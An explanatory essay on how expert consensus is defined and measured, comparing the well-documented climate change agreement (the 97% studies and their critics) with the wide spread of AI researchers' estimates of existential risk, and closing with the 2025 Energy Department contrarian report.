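# Expert Consensus and Dissent on Climate Change and on AI Risk

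## What expert agreement means, and the two claims being compared

Almost all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and the best-known figure for that agreement is about 97%. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have reached no comparable agreement on whether their technology could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. The overview *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of this risk that range from below 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from his fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its figures are second-hand, taken from pages such as Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. But Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that answers to a large 2023 survey of AI researchers also ranged from 0% to 100%.

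The 97% figure for climate change is the share of experts, or of research papers, that accept a statement. An estimate of 10% or 99.9% for AI risk is one person's degree of belief about the future. If every AI researcher put the risk at exactly 10%, they would agree completely that catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible.

### The two claims

The climate claim is that humans have caused most of the recent warming, which instruments have already recorded. The 2010s were about 1.1 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, considers the human role unequivocal.

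The AI claim is that AI may cause a catastrophe, and its exact wording matters more than that of the climate claim. The 2023 survey asked researchers how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as no member of *Homo sapiens* being left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Disempowerment leaves people alive without control of their future. Because the question covers both outcomes, a researcher who thinks extinction nearly impossible can still give a high answer. The question also sets no deadline, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a probability of survival or extinction is meaningless without its time span and assumptions.

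The climate claim explains something that has happened, while the AI claim forecasts something without precedent. Forecasts divide climate experts too. In 1978 the US National Defense University asked 24 experts how the climate would change by 2000. Most expected some warming and named carbon dioxide as the main cause, but their pooled forecast gave a 35% chance of cooling, 30% of little change, and 35% of moderate or large warming. By 2000, the world had warmed by about 0.4 °C since 1970, which was the "moderate" outcome. That forecast could be checked within a generation, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes to test a forecast against, and if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be left to assess it.

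### Consensus, unanimity, dissent and spread

An expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of a defined group of experts. Unanimity is agreement by all of them. Some philosophers, such as Aviezer Tucker, have held that any dissent among the experts means there is no consensus. The philosopher Boaz Miller disagrees in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He points out that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but research, treatment and teaching all proceed on the basis that it does, so it would be odd to say that medicine has no consensus.

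Miller also calculates that if 100 people each have a 95% chance of believing a claim, the chance that all of them believe it is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 believe it is about 99%. A well-supported claim should therefore produce near-agreement, and complete agreement may even be a warning sign. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Miller cites Finnur Dellsén's argument that some people in any open community will resist even compelling evidence, so unanimity suggests that somebody has silenced them.

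The same book discusses a threshold from the philosopher Peter Vickers, who regards a claim as safe from future revision once at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accepts it. He does not want working scientists to use the rule, because a community aiming for 95% could reach it by pressuring doubters.

Dissent is when someone with a claim to expertise publicly rejects what most experts in the field believe. The word is awkward for AI risk because it presupposes a majority view. Spread, meaning the distance between individual estimates, better describes AI researchers' views. An average does not show this spread. The median answer to the 2023 question was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

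### Three choices behind any figure

A figure for expert agreement depends on which claim is chosen, which experts are included and how their views are measured. Changing any of these can change the figure, even if no expert's views have changed.

It is easy to mistake which claim an expert's estimate is about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25% alongside people who were estimating the chance of extinction. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, Amodei gave that range for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity could survive. Some of the spread in estimates therefore comes from people answering different questions, but hardly all of it, since researchers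 who answered the same question also gave estimates from 0% to 100%.

Experts who are split on a strong claim can also reach consensus on a weaker one. The treaty proposal asserts broad agreement in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems whose goals depart from what their makers intended) is a serious threat that somebody should address. Researchers who put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and at 60% could both accept that. The proposal argues for halting a race towards superintelligence, and broad agreement would help its case. One of the surveys it cites only partly supports the claim, since 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and most gave a lower one.

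The choice of which experts to count sets the denominator of a percentage, and it matters just as much for an average. Before a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience nearly the same question that the 2023 survey had asked AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. However, the comparison is imperfect because the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of free answers, and asked more than two years later.

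Researchers commonly use four methods to measure expert agreement. One is the literature count, in which they sort published papers by whether they accept or reject a claim. The result covers only papers, and it depends on the sorters' judgement, as Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to remove that judgement with an algorithm that looks for clusters in the network of citations. Critics replied that a citation can be hostile, and that separating friendly from hostile citations changes the clusters and again requires human judgement.

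Surveys are the natural way to study expert opinion on AI risk because they ask people directly and can collect probabilities. Their weakness is that respondents may understand the same question differently. The sociologist Steve Fuller calls the agreement found in an opinion poll accidental because each person reaches an answer alone, for private reasons, and a pollster can change the result by rephrasing the question.

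Signed statements attract attention because they carry names. In 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The sentence gives no probability, and nobody counted the people who read it and declined to sign, so the share of readers who signed is unknown. Vague terms can also widen agreement. Miller's example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates could endorse one document partly because they had left phrases like "family planning" open to each country's interpretation.

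An assessment is a formal review of the evidence by an appointed body. The IPCC has completed six since 1990, and the nearest counterpart for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Assessors examine evidence as well as opinions, but they also negotiate a common text, which can hide disagreement. In 1956 leading American geneticists published a joint report on atomic radiation through the National Academy of Sciences although they disagreed about safe doses. The historian John Beatty found that they presented a consensus because they feared that physicists would take over the subject if they looked divided, and because they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

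### When agreement is evidence

A layperson who cannot judge the research may still want to infer from experts' agreement that they are right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. Suppose one expert has asserted a claim and another agrees. Let *a* be the chance that the second would agree if the claim were true, and *b* the chance that he would agree if it were false. By Bayes' rule, his agreement multiplies the odds on the claim by *a*/*b*. A disciple who repeats whatever his guru teaches is equally likely to agree in either case, so *a* equals *b* and his agreement leaves the odds unchanged, as would the agreement of a thousand such disciples.

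A majority can be much more reliable than its individual members when their judgements are independent. Under a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Experts read the same journals and train in the same departments, so it is rarely clear how far the theorem applies to them.

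Miller thinks independence is the wrong thing to ask for. Scientists who criticise one another's work usually end with better conclusions than they would have reached alone, and large teams that divide a problem must rely on each other's results. He starts from the question of what best explains a given agreement. Knowledge is one candidate. The others are luck, as when a person reads the correct time from a stopped watch; a shared error that the group has little chance of noticing; and an agreement made for some purpose other than truth, like that of the geneticists. Three conditions make knowledge the best explanation:

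- the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence;
- their view rests on several kinds of evidence that appear to point the same way, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed;
- the group is socially diverse, for instance in its funding, politics, sex and national background.

All three come in degrees. Miller defends the third with an imaginary case in which studies of many different types all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every one. The evidence would be just as varied, but few people would still trust the conclusion. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga accepts that diversity tends to help, but considers it a means to including all the evidence and judging it on several criteria. He also thinks that too much diversity makes shared standards harder to apply.

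The historian of science Naomi Oreskes looks more at how a community behaves. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019) she proposes asking whether its members bring different perspectives, whether they have tried different methods and lines of evidence, whether dissenters have had a proper hearing, whether the community takes in new information and criticises itself, and whether it is demographically mixed. Miller reproduces these questions in his 2024 book and now regards the two approaches as complementary, since hers describes how to reach a trustworthy consensus and his describes how to recognise one.

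Together, these accounts require independent judgement, varied evidence and openness to criticism. These requirements can conflict, because people have to talk to criticise each other's views, and talking makes their opinions less independent. Some psychological studies find that discussion brings groups closer to the truth, while others find that it drives them towards extremes. A survey of individuals protects independence, while an assessment such as the IPCC's relies on criticism, which is a reason to give more weight to a conclusion that both support.

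### One hundred experts and one gauge

A thought experiment shows which condition matters most. One hundred honest, skilled experts must say whether the pressure in a tank is above a safety limit. Each reads the gauge alone, but they all read the same gauge. One in ten gauges of this kind is stuck on "high", and the rest are accurate. Each expert has a 5% chance of misreading the needle, and there was a 50% chance that the pressure was high before anyone read the gauge. About 95 of the 100 experts report high pressure.

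If a single expert had reported high pressure, a listener should have become 87% confident in it. The agreement of the whole group raises this to just 91%, because the other 99 can only confirm where the needle points. A thousand more people reading the same gauge would not raise the listener's confidence further, because a safe tank would produce the same reports one time in ten. A second gauge from another factory, with the same fault rate, would bring the listener to 99% if it also showed high pressure.

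The experts in this story did not copy each other, so their judgements were independent in the ordinary sense, but they lacked varied evidence. Criticism matters because it might lead them to more varied evidence. For that to happen, one of them has to be free to ask whether anybody has tested the gauge, and the others have to take the question seriously.

Something similar happened in Cumbria, in the north of England, after radioactive fallout reached its grazing land in 1986. Radiologists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the grass and lambs would soon fall, and they were repeatedly wrong. Their model was based on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium, but in Cumbria's acid peat it stayed mobile and plants kept absorbing it.

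The case for human-caused warming, by contrast, rests on more than one measurement. Researchers find warming on land, in the oceans and in the lower atmosphere, and no natural process accounts for it. Oreskes notes in *Why Should We Trust Science?* that the IPCC also deliberately mixes nationalities, races and sexes in its chapter-writing teams. She suggests that the motive may be partly political, even where the effect on knowledge is good.

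AI researchers do not meet even the condition of shared meaning as long as some estimate the risk of extinction and others the risk of a civilisational disaster, over different periods. Miller's account implies that when a field is in genuine controversy, nobody may claim that its researchers collectively know the answer. It does not imply that the risk is small, because an individual researcher may have good reasons even if colleagues do not accept them.

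Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. By head count, this is a stronger consensus than human experts have ever had on the question. Kauk doubts that these estimates are independent and thinks they probably echo the models' training text, which includes published expert polls; 18% of the models' written explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Models released from March 2026 onwards gave estimates that are even closer together, but not higher. Kauk allows that some of the agreement may reflect real knowledge of what the systems can do, and proposes training models without the published estimates to see whether they still answer 10%.

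## How the climate consensus was measured

The 97% figure comes from at least three separate studies. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reached it in 2009 by surveying Earth scientists. William Anderegg's team reached it in 2010 from the publication records of researchers who had signed public statements about climate change, and John Cook's team reached it in 2013 by reading the abstracts of research papers. The match is partly a coincidence, because the three teams counted different things and tested claims of different strength. Other studies since 2004 have found between 78% and 100% agreement among climate specialists, and much of the variation comes from how each study worded the claim.

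### The first counts

By 2004 the main American scientific societies had issued statements that humans were changing the climate. Such statements might play down legitimate dissent, so Oreskes, in *Consensus on Climate Change*, looked for dissent in the research literature. She collected 928 journal abstracts published between 1993 and 2003 with the keywords "global climate change". She looked for disagreement with the IPCC's 2001 conclusion that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases.

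Oreskes found that 75% of the papers endorsed this claim, studied the impacts of climate change or proposed ways to limit it. The other 25% dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position. She found no papers that rejected the claim.

Oreskes's figure of 75% endorsement depends on her assumption that anyone who studies the impacts of climate change, or how to limit it, accepts the human cause. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) repeated her search and judged the abstracts by their wording. Of the 894 abstracts kept, only 28% endorsed human causation and 72% took no position. As in her count, none rejected it. A rival count by K.-M. Schulte covered 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 and found 45% endorsing and 6% rejecting. Cook's team searched a similar period and found no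 explicit rejections, where Schulte had found six. They suggested that his shares of endorsements and rejections were higher because their stricter method put more abstracts in the no-position group.

A literature count covers only what researchers chose to write. Doran and Zimmerman surveyed Earth scientists directly, with an online questionnaire that took less than two minutes. They invited 10,257 scientists, mostly at American universities, geological surveys and federal laboratories, and 3,146 (31%) replied. The main question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures", and 82% said yes.

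The 97% comes from a much smaller group of 79 respondents who named climate science as their field and had devoted more than half of their recent papers to climate change. Answers to this question are reported for 77 of them, and 75 (97.4%) said yes. One different answer would have changed the result by more than a percentage point, and if the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the true figure could lie between about 91% and nearly 100%. The question was also mild enough that a scientist who thought humans had caused 30% of the warming could reasonably have answered yes.

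In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and colleagues classified 1,372 researchers as convinced or unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming, without using a questionnaire. Most of the researchers had signed public statements for or against the mainstream view. The team then ranked them by the number of climate papers they had published, and 97–98% of the top 200 were convinced.

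Only 66% of the full list were convinced, but that number has little meaning. The organisers of a statement choose whom to approach, so the balance of signatories partly reflects how hard each side worked to collect names. Ranking by publications reduces this problem but does not remove it, because prolific researchers who never signed anything are still missing.

Some critics doubted that two groups could describe the range of opinion. In a 2010 reply on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the team called the study a first contribution and described the convinced group as accepting that "much" of the warming since the mid-twentieth century is due "in large part" to human emissions. The IPCC attributed "most" of that warming to greenhouse gases, so a researcher could accept the team's statement but hesitate over the IPCC's.

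### What the 97% of 2013 is a percentage of

Cook's 2013 study is the largest of the three and the source of the best-known 97% figure. Its raters were volunteers who contributed to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts the arguments of climate contrarians. They searched a database of journal articles for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". They discarded papers that were not peer-reviewed, had no abstract or were not about the climate, which left 11,944.

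Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing its authors, journal or date. They used a seven-level scale, from an explicit statement that humans are the primary cause of recent warming to an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it. The middle levels covered papers that implied a view. For example, an abstract that called soil carbon storage important for mitigating climate change counted as an implicit endorsement, and one that proposed a natural mechanism as the main cause of warming counted as an implicit rejection. The two raters disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings at first and about 16% after comparing their reasons, and a third person settled the remaining disagreements.

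"Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature" (Cook et al., 2013) found that 3,896 abstracts endorsed human causation, 78 rejected it, 40 described the cause as uncertain and 7,930 took no position. The endorsements are 32.6% of all the abstracts. The paper's 97.1% consensus figure is their share of the 4,014 abstracts left after excluding those that took no position.

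Whether it is fair to leave out papers that stated no position depends on why they stated none. Cook's team, following Oreskes, argued that scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. An abstract about measuring ice thickness by radar, for example, does not need to discuss what causes warming. To test this, the team invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, and 1,200 replied. By their ratings, 62.7% of 2,142 papers endorsed human causation, 35.5% took no position and 1.8% rejected it. Among papers whose abstracts had taken no position, 53.8% endorsed human causation in the full text. Of the papers rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation, almost the same share as in the abstract ratings.

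These ratings make it hard to interpret the abstracts that took no position as hidden dissent. But only 14% of the invited authors replied, and they may not be typical.

The choice of denominator also explains most of the apparent rise from 97% to the "more than 99%" in recent headlines. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied a similar method to a random sample of 3,000 papers published from 2012 to 2020 and found four sceptical ones. Their published percentages use 2,718 of those papers. The table compares the two studies, with each percentage calculated from their counts.

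| | Cook and colleagues, papers from 1991–2011 | Lynas and colleagues, papers from 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the count | 11,944 | 2,718 |
| Endorse human causation | 3,896 | 845 |
| Take no position | 7,930 | 1,869 |
| Uncertain | 40 | no separate figure |
| Reject or doubt it | 78 | 4 |
| Endorsing, out of all papers | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Endorsing, out of papers that endorse or reject | 98.0% | 99.5% |
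| Not rejecting, out of all papers | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Lynas's team stated their main result as a share of all publications, so a paper that never mentions the cause of warming counts towards the consensus. In a university press report, *More than 99.9% of studies agree*, Ramanujan (2021) presented the result as an update of the earlier 97%. When both studies' figures are calculated the same way, the increase is about one and a half points, from 98.0% to 99.5%, and the share of papers that endorse human causation hardly changed. The geologist James Powell also counted only outright rejections. He found 24 among 13,950 articles published up to 2012, so 99.8% did not reject human causation, almost the same share as in Lynas's sample.

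Small decisions also change the figure. The 98.0% in the table excludes the 40 uncertain abstracts, while Cook's published 97.1% counts them as not endorsing the consensus. A poster by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues with the same title gave 98.2%. Counting authors instead of abstracts gives 98.4% of the roughly 10,400 whose abstracts took a position.

Critics also object, correctly, that the 97% figure combines a few papers that call humans the main cause of warming with thousands that merely say or imply that humans cause warming. The 2013 paper set out to measure agreement that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but its raters judged that only 64 abstracts, or 0.5% of the sample, explicitly said so. Some critics concluded that the true consensus was 0.5% or lower, but this counts every author who did not state a proportion as a dissenter, which is a worse mistake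 than leaving out the papers that took no position. The 97% figure is good evidence that researchers accept a human cause and much weaker evidence of how large they think it is.

Many of the endorsements are also weak evidence that the claim is true. A fisheries researcher who takes human-caused warming as a starting point has usually not tested it and is relying on colleagues' findings. Cook's team suggested that later studies could separate papers by how directly they address the cause of warming.

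### Surveys that asked how much

*Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey that put the stronger claim directly to scientists. The survey received replies from 1,868 people who studied the physical climate, the impacts of climate change or ways to limit it. It asked how much of the warming since the mid-twentieth century they attributed to greenhouse gases from human activity. Of the 1,461 who gave a usable answer, 84% said more than half. Among those who had written more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers, the share was 89%. When asked which factors had contributed most, 86% of all respondents with a view, and 91% of those with more than ten papers, put greenhouse gases first or joint first.

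One cause of the lower figures is that the survey team deliberately invited people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science, to be sure of hearing the main criticisms. These signatories made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of them had never published on climate in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Climate science survey questions and responses* (2015), the background report from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency that ran the survey. Their inclusion can explain only part of the gap, because even if all of these roughly 90 people had answered no, leaving them out would raise the 84% to about 90%.

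The wording may have lowered agreement as well. The IPCC's 2007 statement gave a minimum for the warming caused by greenhouse gases alone, and Verheggen and colleagues think this led some scientists to underestimate the gases' effect. Greenhouse gases can cause more warming than thermometers record, because air pollution particles reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming.

The 84% excludes about 400 respondents who gave no definite answer, a fact that readers can't learn from the figure alone. Of everyone who replied, roughly 66% chose "more than half." Many of those excluded probably worked on topics such as crops or energy policy and did not feel able to give a number, so the 66% understates expert agreement.

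A survey of the American Meteorological Society shows the effect of wording most clearly, because its three results come from the same people. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) describes how Neil Stenhouse's team questioned 1,854 members, including 124 climate specialists who mostly published on climate. Of the specialists, 78% said that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused. Another 10% thought that human and natural causes had contributed equally, which brought the total to 88%. A further 6% said that not enough was known to judge the proportions. When the team wrote to them again to ask whether humans had contributed at all, nearly all said yes, which raised the total to 93%. A journalist could truthfully report 78%, 88% or 93% as the share of climate experts who accept human-caused warming.

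Cook and colleagues reviewed these studies in a 2016 paper and put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90–100%, depending on the question, the date and how the sample was chosen. Their table also includes a few results just below that range, such as Verheggen's 89% and a 2005 survey of 433 American climate scientists in which 88.5% agreed that human activities were accelerating global warming. The review was not independent, because Oreskes, Doran, Anderegg and Verheggen were among its coauthors and the 90–100% range comes from their own studies. But others have found similar agreement. In a Pew Research Center survey, 93% of 132 working Earth scientists with doctorates said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity.

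### Richard Tol's critique

The 2016 synthesis was also a reply to the economist Richard Tol, who had published a comment on the 2013 study in the same journal. According to Cook's team, his objections concerned the comparison with other studies, the abstracts with no stated position on human-caused warming, and the rating process.

Tol argued that 97% was an outlier, well above most other estimates. Raw Story's *It's settled*, a column by a co-author of the 2013 study, explains that he reached this view by splitting earlier surveys into subgroups, which gave consensus figures from 7% to 100%. The 7% came from people in Verheggen's survey who had been classed as unconvinced. Cook's team were right to dismiss this figure, because a group selected for its doubt can't represent the profession. They also dismissed the 47% among economic geologists in Doran and Zimmerman's survey, because agreement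 rises with specialisation in climate and economic geologists mostly study ore and fuel deposits. This reply is sound because the aim was to measure the opinion of climate specialists. Tol still has a point, since even among specialists the figures vary enough that 97% should not be quoted as a constant.

In his second argument, Tol counted abstracts that took no position as not endorsing the consensus, which lowers the figure to less than 35%. Cook's team replied, using a comparison from Powell, that nearly all current geology papers don't address whether continents move, so Tol's method would find no consensus among geologists on plate tectonics.

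The example shows that researchers can leave a theory unmentioned without rejecting it, but their silence alone does not show that they accept it. They would also be silent about a question that nobody in their field had studied. Geologists have other evidence that plate tectonics is settled, and the case for a climate consensus needs other evidence too. Some comes from scientists' ratings of their own papers, and more comes from surveys.

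Tol also complained about the lack of controls and reliability tests, communication between the raters, the timing of the ratings and access to the data. Cook and colleagues replied that none of this affected the result, because scientists who rated their own papers had produced the same 97%. Part of Tol's complaint is still valid, since the raters all accepted the consensus, could discuss their disagreements with one another, and had to use judgement in many of the ratings. Cook and colleagues had already named the raters' views as a possible source of bias.

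If bias had turned a true figure of 90% into 97%, the raters would have mistaken about 280 doubtful or dissenting abstracts for endorsements, or one in every 14 they counted as endorsing. The authors' ratings of their own papers do not suggest errors on that scale. For the same 2,142 papers, the raters found 791 endorsements and 12 rejections, while the authors reported 1,342 and 39. The raters missed many endorsements and more than two thirds of the rejections, mostly because a short abstract often does not reveal its author's view. Among papers with a definite position, 98.5% endorsed the consensus by the raters' count and 97.2% by the authors'. The bias therefore looks real but small, about one percentage point, though few authors replied.

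### When the consensus formed

These figures would all have been lower a generation earlier. In 1991 Gallup asked 400 members of two American scientific societies, for meteorology and geophysics, "is human-induced greenhouse warming now occurring?" and 66% said yes. Among the 97 doing research on global warming, 67% said yes. In a 2007 poll of 489 members, 84% said yes. The two polls are the clearest evidence that opinion shifted, because they put the same question to members of the same societies.

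The longest series of surveys is by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, at a German research institute, who questioned climate scientists in 1996, 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2015–16. In 1996 they posted a questionnaire to 1,000 scientists in Germany, the United States and Canada, and 40% replied. Among respondents, 41% agreed that climate change is mostly the result of human causes and 45% disagreed. In 2003, 56% agreed and 30% disagreed.

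The early surveys have serious faults. The question did not specify a period, so someone who studied ice ages could take it to mean climate change in general. The 2003 survey ran online, and critics said its password had reached non-scientists, including members of a mailing list for people who deny climate change. Bray and von Storch replied that statistical tests showed no significant irregularities. For the 2008 survey, they gave each invitee an individual link and asked specifically about "recent or near future" climate change. Agreement rose from 56% to 83.5%, but because both the wording and the sample changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from scientists changing their minds.

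The last three surveys are easier to compare because they repeated the same question. The share of respondents who were very much convinced, the highest point on the scale, that most of the change was human-caused rose from 34.6% in 2008 to 43% in 2013 and 47.7% in 2015–16. In each survey, between 1% and 3% were not convinced at all. The rise at the top of the scale suggests that scientists who already leaned towards human causation became surer of it. In 2013 Bray and von Storch also asked what percentage of recent warming respondents attributed to humans, and 73.3% said at least 70%, while 1.5% said none.

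Shwed and Bearman dated the consensus from citations alone, without surveying anyone or reading the papers. They applied the clustering method mentioned earlier to the citations among 9,432 papers on global warming and climate from 1975 to 2008. Their measure, modularity, is the share of citations that stay inside clusters minus the share expected to by chance. Suppose a field has two clusters of equal size, so that about half of all citations would stay inside a cluster by chance. If 90% actually do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, as one would expect from rival camps that mostly cite their own side. If 55% do, modularity is 0.05, and the division between the camps has nearly disappeared.

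An algorithm divides the papers into the groups that give the highest score, and the researchers track that score over time. A high score indicates a contested field, and a falling score indicates that the old division no longer matters to those working in the field. On this evidence, the climate consensus began to form in the early 1990s, earlier than many had thought, and became as firm as the consensus that smoking causes cancer. The method cannot show which claim the field has agreed on, so it needs support from the abstracts and surveys.

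The consensus seems to have formed later than the early 1990s, since a third of the researchers Gallup polled in 1991 were not convinced that human-caused warming had begun, and fewer than half of Bray and von Storch's respondents agreed in 1996 that it had. Poorly worded survey questions explain some of the conflict with the published literature. The rest may arise because undecided scientists rarely publish papers saying so, which can make the literature look settled while many researchers are still unsure. Cook's team found just 40 abstracts in 21 years that described the cause as uncertain. Among abstracts that took a position, the share endorsing human-caused warming rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a year between 1991 and 2011, so it was already high at the start, although the early years contain few papers.

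The share of abstracts with no position grew much faster, by nearly 0.9 percentage points a year. Shwed and Bearman describe a similar pattern as a spiral, in which researchers settle an intense dispute fairly quickly and then argue about the new questions this raises. Once scientists had stopped debating whether humans were warming the planet, they could study questions such as how fast the ice would melt, and had less and less reason to mention the cause.

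Different specialists may also have been persuaded at different times. A contributor to a blog run by NASA (2013) suggested that experts on how gases absorb and emit radiation reached agreement in the 1980s, atmospheric scientists by the mid-1990s, and those who study oceans and ice in the early 2000s. The writer had no data to test this and hoped that Cook's team would test it with theirs. Surveys of Earth scientists more broadly hint at the same process. In 2021 a team led by Krista Myers reported that 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists agreed that human activity is causing climate change, compared with the 82% that Doran and Zimmerman found with a similar question in 2009. In the new survey, agreement was 98.7% among climate scientists and 100% among those with more than 20 climate papers. The largest change was among economic geologists, whose agreement rose from 47% to 84%, though the two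 surveys did not question the same people and some of the rise may reflect who chose to reply.

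## The climate contrarian minority, and when dissent is manufactured

A climate contrarian is someone who publicly rejects the finding that humans have caused most of the recent warming, or accepts it but denies that the warming matters. Few publishing climate scientists reject the human cause, and several studies in the previous section estimate that 1–3% do.

A larger group accepts that humans contribute but doubts that they have caused most of the warming. In the American Meteorological Society survey, about one in six climate specialists either put the human share at only half or thought that nobody knew enough to say. The minority is therefore larger if it includes everyone who disputes the size of the human share. Neither figure covers scientists who accept the cause but think the harm is exaggerated, because the questions were about the cause.

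The most prominent contrarians are few enough for outsiders to name. In 2025, the US Energy Department published a report by five of them. A blogger wrote that many of the names would have been easy to guess ten years earlier, in a post that Skeptical Science republished as *The new DOE climate report*.

Researchers who agree on the cause of climate change still disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will bring, and this disagreement does not make them contrarians. The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, distinguish sceptical climate scientists, who doubt how valid or useful climate models are, from contrarian scientists, who strongly criticise the whole field and often take part in organised campaigns against it. Because the distinction depends partly on conduct, one scientist with a low estimate of future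 warming can be a sceptic while another with the same estimate is a contrarian.

### What contrarians argue

The largest study of contrarian arguments covers organisations, not scientists. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, sorted the arguments into five groups:

- global warming is not happening;
- humans are not causing it;
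- its effects are not bad;
- the proposed solutions will not work;
- climate science and climate scientists are unreliable.

The team collected 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. They trained a machine-learning model on about 87,000 paragraphs that human coders had classified, then used it to classify about 4.6 million paragraphs. About 515,000 paragraphs contained one of the claims.

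Think tanks mostly attacked climate policies and climate scientists, about equally until 2008, when they began to focus more on policy. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives drafted and narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy does harm. Blogs focused on the science and the scientists. For both think tanks and blogs, the share of claims that warming is not happening, not human-caused or not serious stayed level or fell in recent years. Skeptical Science describes a later version of the model, which classified over half of contrarian claims on Twitter in a six-month period of 2022 as attacks on scientists, activists or other people on the opposing side.

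Some of the classified claims are not contrary to mainstream opinion. Many supporters of climate action also think carbon capture and storage is unproven, for example, though Coan and colleagues say such claims are a small share of their list. John Cook, who led the 97% study, is a co-author, so the work does not come from a neutral party. The counts measure how much these organisations published, not how many dissenting scientists hold each view.

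The team could compare claims with funding from 2003 to 2010 for 14 of the think tanks. For each additional ten percentage points of a think tank's income that came from ten leading conservative donors, the share of its claims attacking climate science and scientists was about four points higher, the share denying the problem was two points higher, and the share attacking solutions was six points lower. The sample is small, and the donors may have chosen think tanks that already made these arguments.

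### The Energy Department's report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five dissenters to review climate science for the government: the climate researchers John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The White House had just dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Wright explained in a foreword, which Curry (2025) reproduced on her blog, that he thought media coverage had left many people with an exaggerated or incomplete view of climate change, and he invited open debate.

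The department published the report on 29 July 2025 and asked for public comments. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Nearly all federal climate regulation under the Clean Air Act depends on that decision.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary (2025), the authors concluded that warming induced by carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed", that aggressive measures against it could do more harm than good, and that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. DieselNet's *US DOE releases critical review of GHG emission impact on US climate* (2025) notes that the authors also stressed that extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster. In these conclusions,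 the authors accept that carbon dioxide causes warming. Their conclusions fall under two categories in Coan's scheme, the claims that the effects are not bad and that the solutions will not work.

Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised a 459-page rebuttal, which more than 85 contributors wrote in under a month and published on 2 September. Kopp told The Guardian (*Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science*, 2025) that scientists had organised their own review once it was clear that the department would not arrange one. He has also said that the report misrepresented his research. Other critics objected that the report's authors had sampled rainfall data selectively and misread the Dust Bowl years of the 1930s. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the draft report produced by DOE's Climate Working Group* (2025)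 cited a count by the website Carbon Brief of more than 100 false or misleading claims.

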